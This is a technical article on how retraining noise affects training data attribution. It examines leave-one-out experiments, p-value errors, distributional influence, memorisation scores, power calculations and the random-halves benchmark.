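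They also conclude that attribution becomes less reliable as models become more complex, and here the evidence is weaker. The main text presents the results for the three-layer network as coming from varied batch orders, which would make the increase on MNIST dramatic, from 0.025 to 0.370. The appendix lists the same numbers under varied starting weights. If the appendix is right, the comparison is between 0.331 and 0.370 on MNIST and between 0.692 and 0.687 on CIFAR-10, which is hardly a difference. (The CIFAR-10 result for the two-layer network with varied batch order also differs between the main comparison, which gives 0.487, and the other tables, which give 0.623.)

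The vision transformer is more complex than the small networks, and it was also pre-trained. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, about as many as the three-layer network has in total. The transformer classified 89% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A network that already recognises most images has less to learn from any one image, so the transformer's high p-values may reflect smaller effects rather than more noise.

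With varied starting weights, the average p-value on MNIST rose from 0.058 for 30 training images to 0.421 for 60 and 0.714 for 90, then fell to 0.675 for 120 and 0.331 for 150, and was 0.374 for 180. On CIFAR-10 it stayed between 0.543 and 0.692 as the training set grew from 100 to 600 images. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger data sets first add noise because they allow more different batches, and that the variation later falls because all the effects become small. With ten runs per size, chance could also explain much of the pattern. For the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images, the average over a sample of 1,000 pairs was 0.761. That agrees with the expected scaling, but the small subsets cover too narrow a range of sizes to test it.

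Some pairs had low p-values in every experiment with the small convolutional networks, and more did when the starting weights were fixed. With the vision transformer, practically none did. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using training data attribution, and testing attribution methods, only on such low-noise pairs. They also warn against judging a method by its stability alone. One method, which compares the directions of two gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003 on MNIST, compared with 0.331 for actual retraining, so it was far more consistent across seeds than the effect it was supposed to estimate.

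### What an average p-value can show

If removals had no effect, a sound test would produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. An average of 0.331 could mean that every pair had a p-value near 0.33, or that a third of the pairs had clear effects and the rest had none. A high p-value doesn't show that a removal had no effect, since more runs might reveal one.

The test itself has a more serious problem. Combining each of the 50 full-data models with each of the 50 removal models gives 2,500 differences in loss. If *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, the test statistic is, apart from its sign,

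$$t=\frac{\text{average difference}}{s/\sqrt{2500}}.$$

This treats the differences as 2,500 independent measurements, but they come from only 100 models. Those models aren't independent either, because the five checkpoints from the end of a run are nearly the same network and share most of that run's random variation. Counting each run as one measurement gives ten on each side, so if the runs are independent, the denominator should be *s*/√10, almost 16 times as large.

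This mistake makes p-values too small. If removals had no effect and all the runs were independent, the average p-value for normally distributed losses would be about 0.04 instead of 0.5. Even if the checkpoints were independent as well, the average would be only about 0.09. Nguyen and colleagues take their average p-value of 0.025 on MNIST to mean that almost every training image consistently influences every test image. By this calculation, noise alone could produce an average nearly as low.

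The highest averages, such as 0.692 and 0.786, point to an error in the opposite direction, because a sound test would average 0.5 when nothing has an effect. The likely reason is that the runs with and without an image started from the same weights and probably used the same batch orders, so much of their noise is shared and cancels in the average difference. The standard deviation *s* hardly reflects this cancellation, because most of the 2,500 differences combine models from different seeds. A better test would average the five checkpoints of each run, subtract each full-data run from its paired removal run, and use the ten resulting differences.

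The p-values therefore don't have their usual meaning, but they still reflect the size of the average difference relative to *s*. In this formula, a p-value of 0.69 corresponds to an average difference of about 0.8% of *s*, and a p-value of 0.05 to about 4%. So for a typical CIFAR-10 pair, the average difference was roughly a hundredth of the variation between single, unpaired comparisons. This supports the main conclusion of Nguyen and colleagues, that noise usually hides the effect of one example. But a "low-noise" pair can also be very noisy, because an average difference of only 4% of *s* is enough to qualify. And among 250,000 pairs, even a sound test would give about 12,500 p-values below 0.05 by chance.

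### Comparing the whole distribution of outputs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about the same difficulty, and argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Training on a data set produces a distribution of possible models, one for each seed, and removing an example changes that distribution. Attribution should therefore predict how the distribution of readouts changes, rather than the outcome of a particular run.

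They define the distributional influence of an example as the difference between the readout's distribution with the example and its distribution without it. The difference between the two averages is the expected leave-one-out effect, apart from the sign. One can also compare the variances, or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution have to move to turn it into the other. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the version they use is

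$$W=\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2}.$$

Suppose removing an example leaves the average loss on a query at 0.5 but raises the standard deviation of the loss across training runs from 0.1 to 0.3. The expected leave-one-out effect is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 because training with the example makes the loss more consistent.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues saw something similar when they fitted networks to a small artificial data set with one input and one output. Removing one point moved the average prediction most, but removing a different point gave the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing that second point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs.

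The choice of measure also changed the rankings on real data. The experiment used 20 reduced versions of a data set, each missing a random tenth, with 50 models trained on each version. The removals were then ranked by their influence on each query. For MNIST, the top two removals by average shift and the top two by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 54%. The overlap between average shift and change in variance was only 11%, about what chance would give. Very small effects are harder to interpret with the Wasserstein distance, because even two finite sets of runs on the same data have a distance above zero. Small values therefore need to be compared with that baseline.

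Their leave-one-out experiment used UCI Concrete, a data set for predicting the strength of concrete from eight inputs. They trained a network with three hidden layers on all the data with 500 seeds, and did the same leaving out one of four chosen examples at a time, for 2,500 runs in total. The readout was the network's prediction for one fixed query. They compared the actual readouts with those predicted by unrolled differentiation, a method that follows training step by step and calculates how the final weights would change if the example counted for less.

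Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the correlation between predicted and actual readouts was close to zero for single models. The distributions for the four removals overlapped almost completely, and the differences between their averages were visible only in a magnified plot. The correlation between predicted and actual averages rose as they averaged over more seeds, approaching 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. They chose seeds independently for the full-data and removal runs, so the result didn't depend on pairing runs by seed.

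This is what we would expect if the noise hid a small but real effect. It also fits the result of K and Søgaard, who averaged over 20 models and still found almost no agreement on one of their two tasks, since 20 may have been too few. But the final correlation is based on four removed examples and one query. If the predicted and actual averages were unrelated and normally distributed, four points would still give a correlation of 0.9 or more one time in twenty. The experiment shows that averaging can recover leave-one-out effects in at least one small case, but not how often this works or how many seeds a large model would need.

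In a later version of the paper, Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a practical test with more data. They trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds and used influence functions to choose 5,000 images whose removal should reduce the validation loss. They either chose a separate set for each seed and retrained with that seed, or chose one set for all the seeds using the average prediction across them. Both methods improved accuracy, but removing the shared set improved it more on average. If influence functions could predict the effect on a particular run, removing the separate sets should have worked at least as well.

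An average over seeds suits someone who wants to improve a data set for future training, because it shows what usually happens. But a tiny average shift may do little to explain why one model made a mistake, because that model could have behaved differently from most others trained on the same data. For explaining a single model's mistake, the advice of Nguyen and colleagues to look for effects that are consistent across seeds makes more sense.

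### Rare examples with large effects

Some effects are both large and consistent. Feldman and Zhang looked for them with the random-subset design described earlier. They measured how strongly a network memorises a training example (*x*, *y*) by comparing the probability of a correct answer on that same example with and without it:

$$\text{memorisation}=\Pr[\text{correct on }x\mid\text{trained with }(x,y)]-\Pr[\text{correct on }x\mid\text{trained without }(x,y)].$$

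A typical photograph of a dog has a score near zero, because a network trained without it would learn how to label it from other photographs of dogs. A photograph with a wrong label can have a score near one, because the network would not learn to give it that label from the rest of the data. Replacing *x* in both terms with a test image gives the influence of the training example on that test image.

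ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Each image was in the training subsets of about 1,400 of the 2,000 ImageNet models and was left out of about 600. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. For these images, the effect of an image on itself clearly does not follow the one over *n* scaling.

Large effects on other images are much rarer. In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the probability of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so there are about 64 million same-class pairs, and roughly one in 39,000 met both conditions. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, and for 1,298 of these only one training image had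 such a large effect.

Noise is unlikely to have produced these pairs. Because each prediction is either right or wrong, the standard error of an influence estimate is at most about 0.024 with this many models. (Feldman and Zhang's general error bound is looser, about 0.05.) The threshold of 0.15 is six times that maximum standard error, so almost none of the 64 million pairs should reach it by chance. Some estimates just above the threshold are probably too high, because choosing the largest estimates favours those that noise has raised. Random subsets can also make an image seem more important than it would be in the full data set.

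The pattern fits Feldman's earlier theory that image collections contain many small groups of unusual examples. A network can learn such a group only if it has seen a member, so removing the only one in the training set makes the network fail on similar test images. Most of the pairs that Feldman and Zhang inspected did look obviously alike. Repeating the analysis on CIFAR-100 with other network designs gave strongly correlated sets of memorised images and influential pairs, so the large effects depend more on the data than on the particular network.

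Some memorised images don't help. The images with high scores were a mixture of unusual but correct examples, outliers and wrong labels, and the score alone doesn't separate them. They were still useful as a group. Removing the 32% of ImageNet images with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of random images.

Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, where the images are less varied and each class has thousands of examples. Feldman and Zhang did find some influential pairs there, although an earlier study using direct leave-one-out retraining had found none. An experimenter limited to a few runs is therefore most likely to see a clear effect by removing an unusual training image that resembles the query and has no close substitutes in the rest of the data.

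## How many runs are needed, and how should a small or inconsistent change be read?

For an ordinary training example, the effect is so small compared with the noise that an experimenter has to average over many runs. The expected leave-one-out effect is a difference between two averages over seeds. The obvious way to estimate it is to train *R* models without the example and *R* models on all the data, and subtract one average readout from the other:

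$$\hat\Delta=\frac1R\sum_{i=1}^{R} f_q(S\setminus z,\xi'_i)\;-\;\frac1R\sum_{i=1}^{R} f_q(S,\xi_i)$$

K and Søgaard recommend deciding which data to remove based on scores averaged over several models, rather than scores from a single model. The average is more trustworthy when its standard error is small. The standard error measures how much the average would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment with new seeds.

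### Standard error and power

Suppose the readout has variance σ² between runs, with or without the example, and all 2*R* runs are independent. Averaging divides each variance by *R*, and subtracting one average from the other adds the two variances, so

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2}{R}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}.$$

Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many runs.

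Paired runs can do better. If a seed that happens to give a high loss on the full data also gives a high loss without the example, much of the noise cancels in the subtraction. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this identity to compare two language models on the same questions. For two training runs that share a seed and whose readouts have correlation *r*, it gives

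$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{R}}.$$

Here is an invented example. The loss on a query has a standard deviation of 0.010 between runs, and removing a certain training example raises the expected loss by 0.001. By the usual 5% criterion, an experimenter reports an effect when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To find this effect in 80% of experiments (a power of 80%), the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.80 in total. The standard error can then be at most 0.001/2.80, or about 0.00036, which requires

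$$R=2\left(\frac{2.80\times0.010}{0.001}\right)^2\approx 1{,}570$$

runs with the example and as many without it. If the losses of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, about 157 pairs are enough.

| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs needed for 80% power | Chance that a single pair gives the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,570 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 785 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 157 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 16 | 76% |

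(With as few as 16 pairs, the experimenter also has to allow for a poor estimate of the spread, which raises the number to about 18.)

The last column applies to anyone who can do only one run with the example and one without. Even at a correlation of 0.9, the sign of the result is not much more reliable than chance.

This example assumes a true effect one tenth the size of the noise, but real effects can be much smaller. For the hard CIFAR-10 image in Jordan's study, the noise would be about 24,000 times the effect of an average training image, and the same formula then requires about nine billion runs on each side. No experiment will measure such an effect just by adding runs, and it is better to know that before training anything. Miller recommends such a power calculation for language-model evaluations. For retraining, the experimenter can get a rough value of σ from a handful of full-data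 runs, and then has to decide how small an effect would still matter.

An experiment with many removals can also compare each one with the same full-data runs. If the runs are independent and there are *K* removals, the standard error for a fixed total number of runs is smallest with √*K* times as many full-data runs as runs per removal, or about seven times as many for 50 removals. But a chance error in the full-data average then makes every removal look more harmful, or every removal look more helpful, than it is.

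### When pairing stops helping

If deleting the example makes the second run of a pair converge to a different solution, *r* falls towards zero and the paired formula reduces to the unpaired one. Pairing does no harm in this case, but an experimenter who planned for 157 pairs needs 1,570.

Jordan's figures suggest that pairing runs can save as little as one run in a hundred. Runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images, while runs that shared a seed but differed in one starting weight disagreed on 5.14%. A correlation of *r* between paired runs lowers this share by roughly the fraction *r*, so the correlation here seems to be about 0.01.

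Pairing should work much better for removals from fine-tuning data, because Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks to be very stable. Timing also matters, because paired runs are identical until the removed example first comes up. In a single pass through the data, 99.5% of the examples first come up after the first 0.5% of training, and by then the image classifiers of Kwok and colleagues had become much less sensitive to disturbances. Pairing might therefore work well for large language models that see most of their data once. This is a guess from experiments on small networks, but a few pairs of runs would be enough to check it.

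The experimenter can analyse the results without knowing the correlation *r* in advance. Subtracting the full-data readout from the removal readout within each pair gives *R* differences, and the standard error of their mean is their standard deviation divided by √*R*.

### Five small changes

Suppose an experimenter trains five pairs of models and finds that removing an example changes the loss on a query by +0.004, −0.002, +0.003, −0.001 and +0.001 (these numbers are also invented). The average change is +0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.00255, so the standard error is 0.00255/√5, or 0.00114. Five values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, instead of 1.96. The interval runs from about −0.002 to +0.004.

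The positive average does not show that the example helped. If the example had no effect, about 43% of experiments would still give an average at least this far from zero. Three positive changes out of five are no evidence either. Even five positive changes would not meet the 5% criterion on their signs alone. If positive and negative changes were equally likely, all five would have the same sign in one experiment out of sixteen, or about 6%.

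Reporting that the example had no effect would also be wrong, because the interval includes both zero and +0.004, which is four times the average. The best single guess is an effect of +0.001, which would be worth knowing about if many similar examples had it too. The mixed signs don't show that the effect is inconsistent, because a constant true effect of +0.001 plus ordinary retraining noise would produce them quite often.

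More pairs could settle the matter. If the true effect is 0.001 and the true standard deviation is 0.00255, about 53 pairs give 80% power. But a standard deviation estimated from five values is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.0015 to 0.0073, so the number of pairs needed could be anywhere from about 20 to more than 400. Adding pairs one at a time and stopping once the result becomes significant produces too many false positives, because each new test is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two neural-network designs for agents in small grid worlds, avoids this problem by fixing 30 seeds, and the rule for choosing them, in a plan file written before any run started. Both designs used the same seeds.

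Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test. The experimenter first decides how large a change would matter, then tests whether the data rule out changes of at least that size in both directions. This requires the 90% interval to lie entirely within the chosen bounds. The level is 90% because each direction gets its own test at the 5% level. For the five changes above, the interval runs from −0.0014 to +0.0034. If the experimenter had decided beforehand that only changes of 0.005 or more matter, they could conclude that the effect is negligible. With bounds of ±0.002, they could not. If the standard deviation were 0.00255, showing that an effect is within ±0.001 would take nearly 60 pairs, even if the true effect were exactly zero.

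The bounds have to be set before the interval is known, because afterward anyone can find bounds that fit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adopts equivalence tests from an earlier instrument that fixed its bounds in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) makes a similar placebo comparison between sound machine-learning pipelines that differ only in their seeds. For random forests (averages of many decision trees), a new seed reversed which algorithm looked better 10.4% of the time. For logistic regression, which involved no randomness in that study, the scores didn't vary.

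If the paired runs in a remove-and-retrain experiment are fully deterministic, repeating the full-data run with the same seed produces an identical model, so it can't serve as a control. Slightly changing one starting weight and retraining on the full data would work instead, because it shows how far two runs drift apart after a change unrelated to the data.

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) use such tests to define influence. An example is influential if models trained with it are easy to distinguish from models trained without it. When both sets of readouts follow bell curves with the same spread, the measure is the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation between runs, which is 0.1 in the first invented example. They reason that if a test can't distinguish the two sets of models, removing the example wouldn't matter. That is reasonable when the test uses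 the complete distributions of readouts, but with five pairs, failing to find a difference may only mean that there were too few runs. The paper says that measuring influence this way directly would take hundreds of retrainings both with and without the data.

They also give a case in which even an accurate average would mislead. Removing one example raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while removing another raises it by 1 point in only one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but the power calculation above fits only the steady one. With five pairs, there is a 59% chance that the occasional effect would not appear, and it takes 29 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The individual changes are therefore worth examining as well as their average.

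### Fifty removals with fifty seeds

The GPT-2 small experiment by Li and colleagues follows much of this advice. They removed 50 of 1,024 text sequences one at a time, with 50 paired seeds. Each run made three passes through the data (384 steps), without dropout and with only deterministic GPU operations. They picked the 50 sequences at random before computing any attribution scores, so the test is fairer than one like Koh and Liang's, which covered only the examples that the tested formula ranked highest.

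For each of 487 queries, the LoRIF paper averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds, which gave 50 measured effects. It then computed the rank correlation between these effects and an attribution method's scores, and averaged the correlations over the queries. The average was 0.365 (95% interval 0.353 to 0.377) for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores compressed gradients, and 0.397 (0.385 to 0.408) for LoRIF, the paper's own method. LoRIF compresses each stored gradient further, which lets it start from a more detailed gradient.

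Both methods therefore partly predict the ranking of real leave-one-out effects. This is encouraging, given that K and Søgaard found near-zero agreement between single pairs of seeds. It also fits the concrete-strength experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, where a clear correlation appeared only after averaging over many seeds.

The result is less informative about the size of the effects. A measured effect is the average loss without a sequence minus the average loss on the full data. For a given query, the full-data loss is the same for all 50 sequences, so subtracting it can't change their order. The correlation would be the same whether every removal hurt the query or every removal helped it. Li and colleagues report how well the methods order the effects, but not how many of the 24,350 effects differ clearly from zero. With 50 pairs and a correlation of 0.9 between paired runs, an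 experiment has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.18σ and would often miss smaller ones.

The narrow intervals also omit the uncertainty that comes from the choice of seeds and removed sequences. Li and colleagues computed the intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 487 queries at random from the original 487, with repeats, recalculated the average correlation, and did this 10,000 times. This shows how much the average would vary with a different sample of queries, but it uses the same 50 seeds and the same 50 removed sequences every time.

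The correlation could depend heavily on which sequences were removed. For a single query, a correlation of about 0.4 based on 50 removals has a margin of error of roughly ±0.25. Averaging over 487 queries reduces this margin only to the extent that the errors differ between queries. If the 50 sequences include a few whose effects are unusually easy to predict, the correlation could be too high for many queries at once. The real margin is therefore somewhere between the reported ±0.012 and ±0.25, but the published figures aren't enough to determine where. Even as a measure of variation between queries, ±0.012 may be too small, because Li and colleagues cut the queries from continuous text and neighbouring ones can come from the same article.

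The comparison between LoRIF and LoGRA is safer than either figure alone, because both methods faced the same removals, seeds and queries, and much of the luck affects both. To get a proper interval for the difference of 0.032, one would resample seeds, removals and queries and recompute both correlations each time. (The intervals for their group removals, which used three seeds, also resample only queries.)

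Li and colleagues computed the attribution scores on the full-data models from the same 50 seeds. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* instead assumes separate seeds for the scores and the retraining, so that the two don't share chance errors. Shared errors probably have little effect with 50 seeds, but separate seeds would have ruled them out.

### Results from one seed

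Many experiments on training data use a single seed for each data set, so their results can't show how large the noise is. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a public competition entry whose error rate fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew, which looked like the benefit of more data. The training sets were nested, so going from a larger set to a smaller one is equivalent to removing examples and retraining. When the team repeated all four sizes with three new seeds, the average error rate stayed between 0.0397 and 0.0407, which showed that the apparent benefit came from the seed.

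Running two seeds is only a little better than running one, because a standard deviation estimated from two runs is very imprecise. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares each gain from adding data with the standard deviation between seeds, and lists no standard deviation where there is only one seed. It classes a gain of 2.9 points as within the noise, and a gain of 2.2 points, from using 75% of the data instead of 50%, as larger than the noise. But the 2.2-point gain comes from two runs at the smaller size, with a standard deviation of 0.73, and one run at the larger size. If the noise is the same at both sizes, a *t*-test gives a p-value of about 0.25 for this gain, so it isn't convincing either.

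### The largest effects are usually overestimates

When many removals are measured, an example can have one of the largest estimated effects because its true effect is large or because noise inflated the estimate. Suppose that 1,000 examples have no effect and the standard error of each estimate is 0.001. The most helpful-looking example will then appear to have an effect of about +0.003, and the most harmful-looking one about −0.003. Either would look highly significant if it were the only example measured.

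If the examples do have real effects, the estimates at the top are still too large on average. Let the true effects vary between examples with a standard deviation of τ around zero, and let each estimate have standard error *s*. If both follow bell curves, the best guess for a true effect is the estimate multiplied by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

With τ = 0.001, the earlier noise level, a correlation of 0.9 and one pair of runs per example, this factor is 1/21, so a measured effect of +0.010 suggests a true effect of about +0.0005. With 157 pairs per example, the factor is 0.89, and the measured effects need little correction.

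This explains much of why K and Søgaard's lists of the most influential examples changed so much with the starting weights. Each list consisted largely of examples whose measured influence happened to be high with one particular seed. The simplest protection is to choose the examples with one set of seeds and measure their effects again with new ones. The selection doesn't bias the second measurement because it didn't use it.

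### Many queries cannot replace many seeds

Testing one removal on many queries takes no additional training, so it is easy to collect thousands of comparisons. If none of the 24,350 effects in an experiment like Li and colleagues' were real, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 1,200 of them. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.75 standard errors. For 80% power, the earlier example then needs about 625 pairs instead of 157. A less strict method limits the expected share of false alarms among the effects reported. An experimenter with one main question can avoid most of the problem by naming a single query and removal in advance.

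The comparisons are also not independent, because all the queries share the same training runs. If a removal run happens to end up slightly worse overall, the loss rises on hundreds of queries at once, and the example seems to have helped nearly all of them. Suppose the paired change on each query has variance *s*² between seeds, and the changes on any two queries have correlation ρ. The average change over *Q* queries and *R* pairs then has variance

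$$\frac{s^2}{R}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{Q}\right).$$

Adding seeds shrinks every part of the variance, but adding queries shrinks only the part that contains *Q*. With 487 queries and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the average is about as precise as an average of ten independent queries. Treating all 487 as independent would give a standard error seven times too small.

Miller describes a similar problem in language-model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. But Miller treats the models as fixed and the questions as a sample, so these standard errors help judge whether a difference between two trained models would hold on other questions. A remove-and-retrain experiment on one query has a fixed question and a sample of models, so its standard error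 has to be calculated from the variation between runs.

The uncertainty in an average over queries can be estimated by averaging the change over all queries within each pair of runs, then measuring the spread between pairs. Five pairs give five numbers, however many queries there are. *Memory or a Clock?* also estimates separately how much of the variation comes from seeds, test maps and repeated evaluation, and computes intervals for these estimates by resampling whole seeds.

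### What an average test loss can hide

Experimenters often report only the change in average loss over a test set. Suppose that removing an example raises the loss by 0.010 on half of the queries and lowers it by 0.010 on the other half. The average doesn't change, although the example affected every query. The average can even move in the opposite direction from the loss on most queries. If a removal lowers the loss by 0.001 on 99 queries and raises it by 0.2 on one, the average over the 100 queries rises by about 0.001. Someone who looked only at the average would call the example helpful, even though removing it improved 99% of the predictions.

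*Phantom Gains* (2026) separately counts the problems that language models gain and lose when they train on their own output. For a method based on majority voting, accuracy rose by 0.040 with one seed and fell by 0.028 and 0.010 with two others. On a common set of 175 problems, the models gained 20, 19 and 18 and lost 11, 29 and 24. The gains were nearly the same each time, and the inconsistency came from the losses.

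But retraining noise also produces opposite changes on individual queries, so these changes don't prove that the data had opposite effects. In the competition entry described above, two models trained on the same 2,000 items with different seeds had the same error rate of 0.039 but disagreed on 17 test items. Averaging the absolute changes keeps rises and falls from cancelling, but noise still inflates the average. If a removal has no effect and each measured change follows a bell curve with standard error *s*, the average absolute change is still about 0.8*s*.

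A better check is to split the seeds into two halves, with no run shared between them, and measure the change in each query's loss separately in each half. If the removal raises the loss on some queries and lowers it on others, the loss should tend to rise on the same queries in both halves. If the changes are only noise, a query whose loss rose in the first half is no more likely than any other query to show a rise in the second.

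## Why do benchmarks train on random halves of the data, and how does noise lower their scores?

Averaging over more runs reduces retraining noise only slowly, so many benchmarks of attribution methods instead change the training set enough for the effect to stand out from the noise. They train models on random halves of the data and judge a method by how well it predicts which halves are good for a given query.

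### From datamodels to a benchmark

The approach grew out of the datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues, the linear formulas that they fitted to 300,000 networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. In the formula for a given query, each training example *i* has a weight θᵢ, and the predicted readout for a model trained on the subset *S* is

$$\theta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i .$$

They recorded each network's margin, which is its raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. Recording only whether the answer was right would have discarded the network's confidence. They then fitted the weights to the recorded margins, with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero, because a given query probably depends on few of the training images. Without the penalty, weights fitted to 300,000 networks predicted new results worse than weights fitted to 10,000 networks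 with a well-chosen penalty.

To test the formulas, Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual averages was above 0.99. This correlation pools many test images, so a formula that only reflected which images are easy would also do fairly well. But the paper also plots three randomly chosen test images separately, and predicted and actual averages are closely related for each.

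Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this test into a benchmark for other methods. They were dissatisfied with the alternatives. Looking at the top-ranked training examples is subjective, measuring true leave-one-out effects takes too much computation for large models, and success at a related task, such as finding wrong labels, may depend on the details of that task. Their own measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), uses the fact that most attribution methods treat the importance of a group as the sum of its members' scores. Those scores can therefore take the place of the weights in a datamodel. The procedure is as follows:

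1. Draw 100 random halves of the training set.
2. Train five models with different seeds on each half, and average their readouts on each query.
3. For each half, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
4. For each query, compute the Spearman correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 averaged readouts, then average this correlation over 2,000 queries.

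This takes 500 training runs, which can then test any number of methods on any number of queries. Park and colleagues call datamodels an "oracle" for this benchmark because their weights are fitted to exactly the quantity the benchmark measures. But fitting them well can take tens or hundreds of thousands of models, so they are more useful as a standard of comparison than as a practical method.

### An example with four subsets

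Suppose a training set has six examples, A to F, and an attribution method gives them scores of +3, +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2 for some query. The readout is the log-odds of the correct class, so a positive score means that the example helps. An experimenter trains on four random halves and gets these (invented) results:

| Examples in the half | Sum of scores | Readout averaged over many runs | Readout of a single run |
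|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| B, C, D | 3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| A, D, F | 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| C, E, F | −2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With four subsets, the Spearman correlation is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. The method's predictions rank the two middle subsets in the opposite order from the averaged readouts. Each is off by one place, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

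If the experimenter had trained only one model per subset, the last column would have been the reference. Two subsets would then have been off by two places each, giving a correlation of 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. Noise alone would have lowered the score from 0.8 to 0.2, since the method and the expected readouts are the same. With only four subsets, noise could also have raised the score by chance, but over many subsets and queries it lowers the score of any method that has some predictive power.

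### Why halves give more signal than single deletions

Suppose that effects really do add up, so that each training example contributes a fixed amount to the expected readout. Let *s* be the standard deviation of these contributions across the training set. If each random subset retains a fraction α of the *n* examples, the expected readouts of the subsets have a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{n\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

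With 50,000 training examples, removing one at random gives a spread of about *s*, while removing a random half gives a spread of about 112*s*. The spread isn't 25,000 times larger, even though 25,000 times as many examples are removed, because each half contains a similar mixture of helpful and harmful examples, and most of their contributions cancel. The noise-to-signal ratio compares variances, so if the noise stays the same, the ratio is 12,500 times smaller for halves than for single deletions.

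The product α(1 − α) is largest when α is one half, so halves give the largest spread. Halves also make the best use of each training run, because estimating an example's weight requires both models trained with it and models trained without it. When Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on halves of CIFAR-10, each image was present for about 150,000 networks and absent for the rest. They needed 1.5 million networks trained on tenths of the data to have each image present 150,000 times, and 600,000 trained on three quarters to have each image absent 150,000 times.

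If the effects of examples add up, training on random halves measures the same thing as deleting single examples. The Pearson correlation between predicted and expected readouts over random subsets then equals the correlation between the attribution scores and the true contributions over all the training examples. This holds for any fraction α of the data that the subsets retain, so without noise a method's score would not depend on α.

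Bae, Lin and colleagues measured how scores depend on the fraction of the data in each subset in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024). The paper introduces SOURCE, an attribution method that uses a few saved checkpoints to approximate how an example affects the course of training. They compared it with four other methods, including influence functions and TRAK, on subsets of different sizes. SOURCE came first and the order of the methods stayed mostly the same, whatever the fraction. The exception was subsets that lacked only one training example, for which the scores of all the methods dropped significantly.

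We would expect every method's score to drop if the retrained models were too noisy to serve as a reference. Bae and colleagues interpret the drop this way, citing Nguyen and colleagues' finding that noise often hides the effect of removing a single example. The cause can't be that the effects of the removed examples fail to add up, because only one example is missing. It remains possible that the methods are better at predicting what happens when models train on half the data, as in Bae and colleagues' other comparisons, than when they train on nearly all of it.

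### What the score leaves out

The effects of individual examples don't necessarily add up, and people want to explain the model trained on all the data, not one trained on half of it. Suppose a network classifies a query correctly whenever its training set includes at least one of two nearly identical photographs. Removing only one photograph from the full data set then has no effect. But in random halves, the other photograph is missing about half the time, so each one raises the probability of a correct answer by about 0.5 on average. A method that correctly gives both photographs a leave-one-out effect of zero would do worse on this benchmark than a method that gives both a positive score.

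Ilyas and colleagues describe the same issue for larger groups. If the query is a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky, even a fairly large subset contains plenty of similar pictures, and the readout hardly varies. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of the group, so fitting to them reveals the group's importance and divides it among the members. Small subsets work poorly for an unusual query that depends on two or three training images, because they nearly always lack those images and much of the other data too. In one of their examples, a datamodel fitted to tenths of the data found a set of near-duplicates of the test image that a datamodel fitted to halves missed. In other cases the reverse happened. A ranking based on halves therefore applies to one particular scale of removal.

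Assuming additivity also favors methods that already make that assumption. Datamodels make it explicitly, and influence functions make it implicitly by approximating the readout as a linear function of the weights on the training examples. A method that predicted how examples substitute for one another would have to reduce its predictions to a single score per example, unless the benchmark allowed other kinds of prediction.

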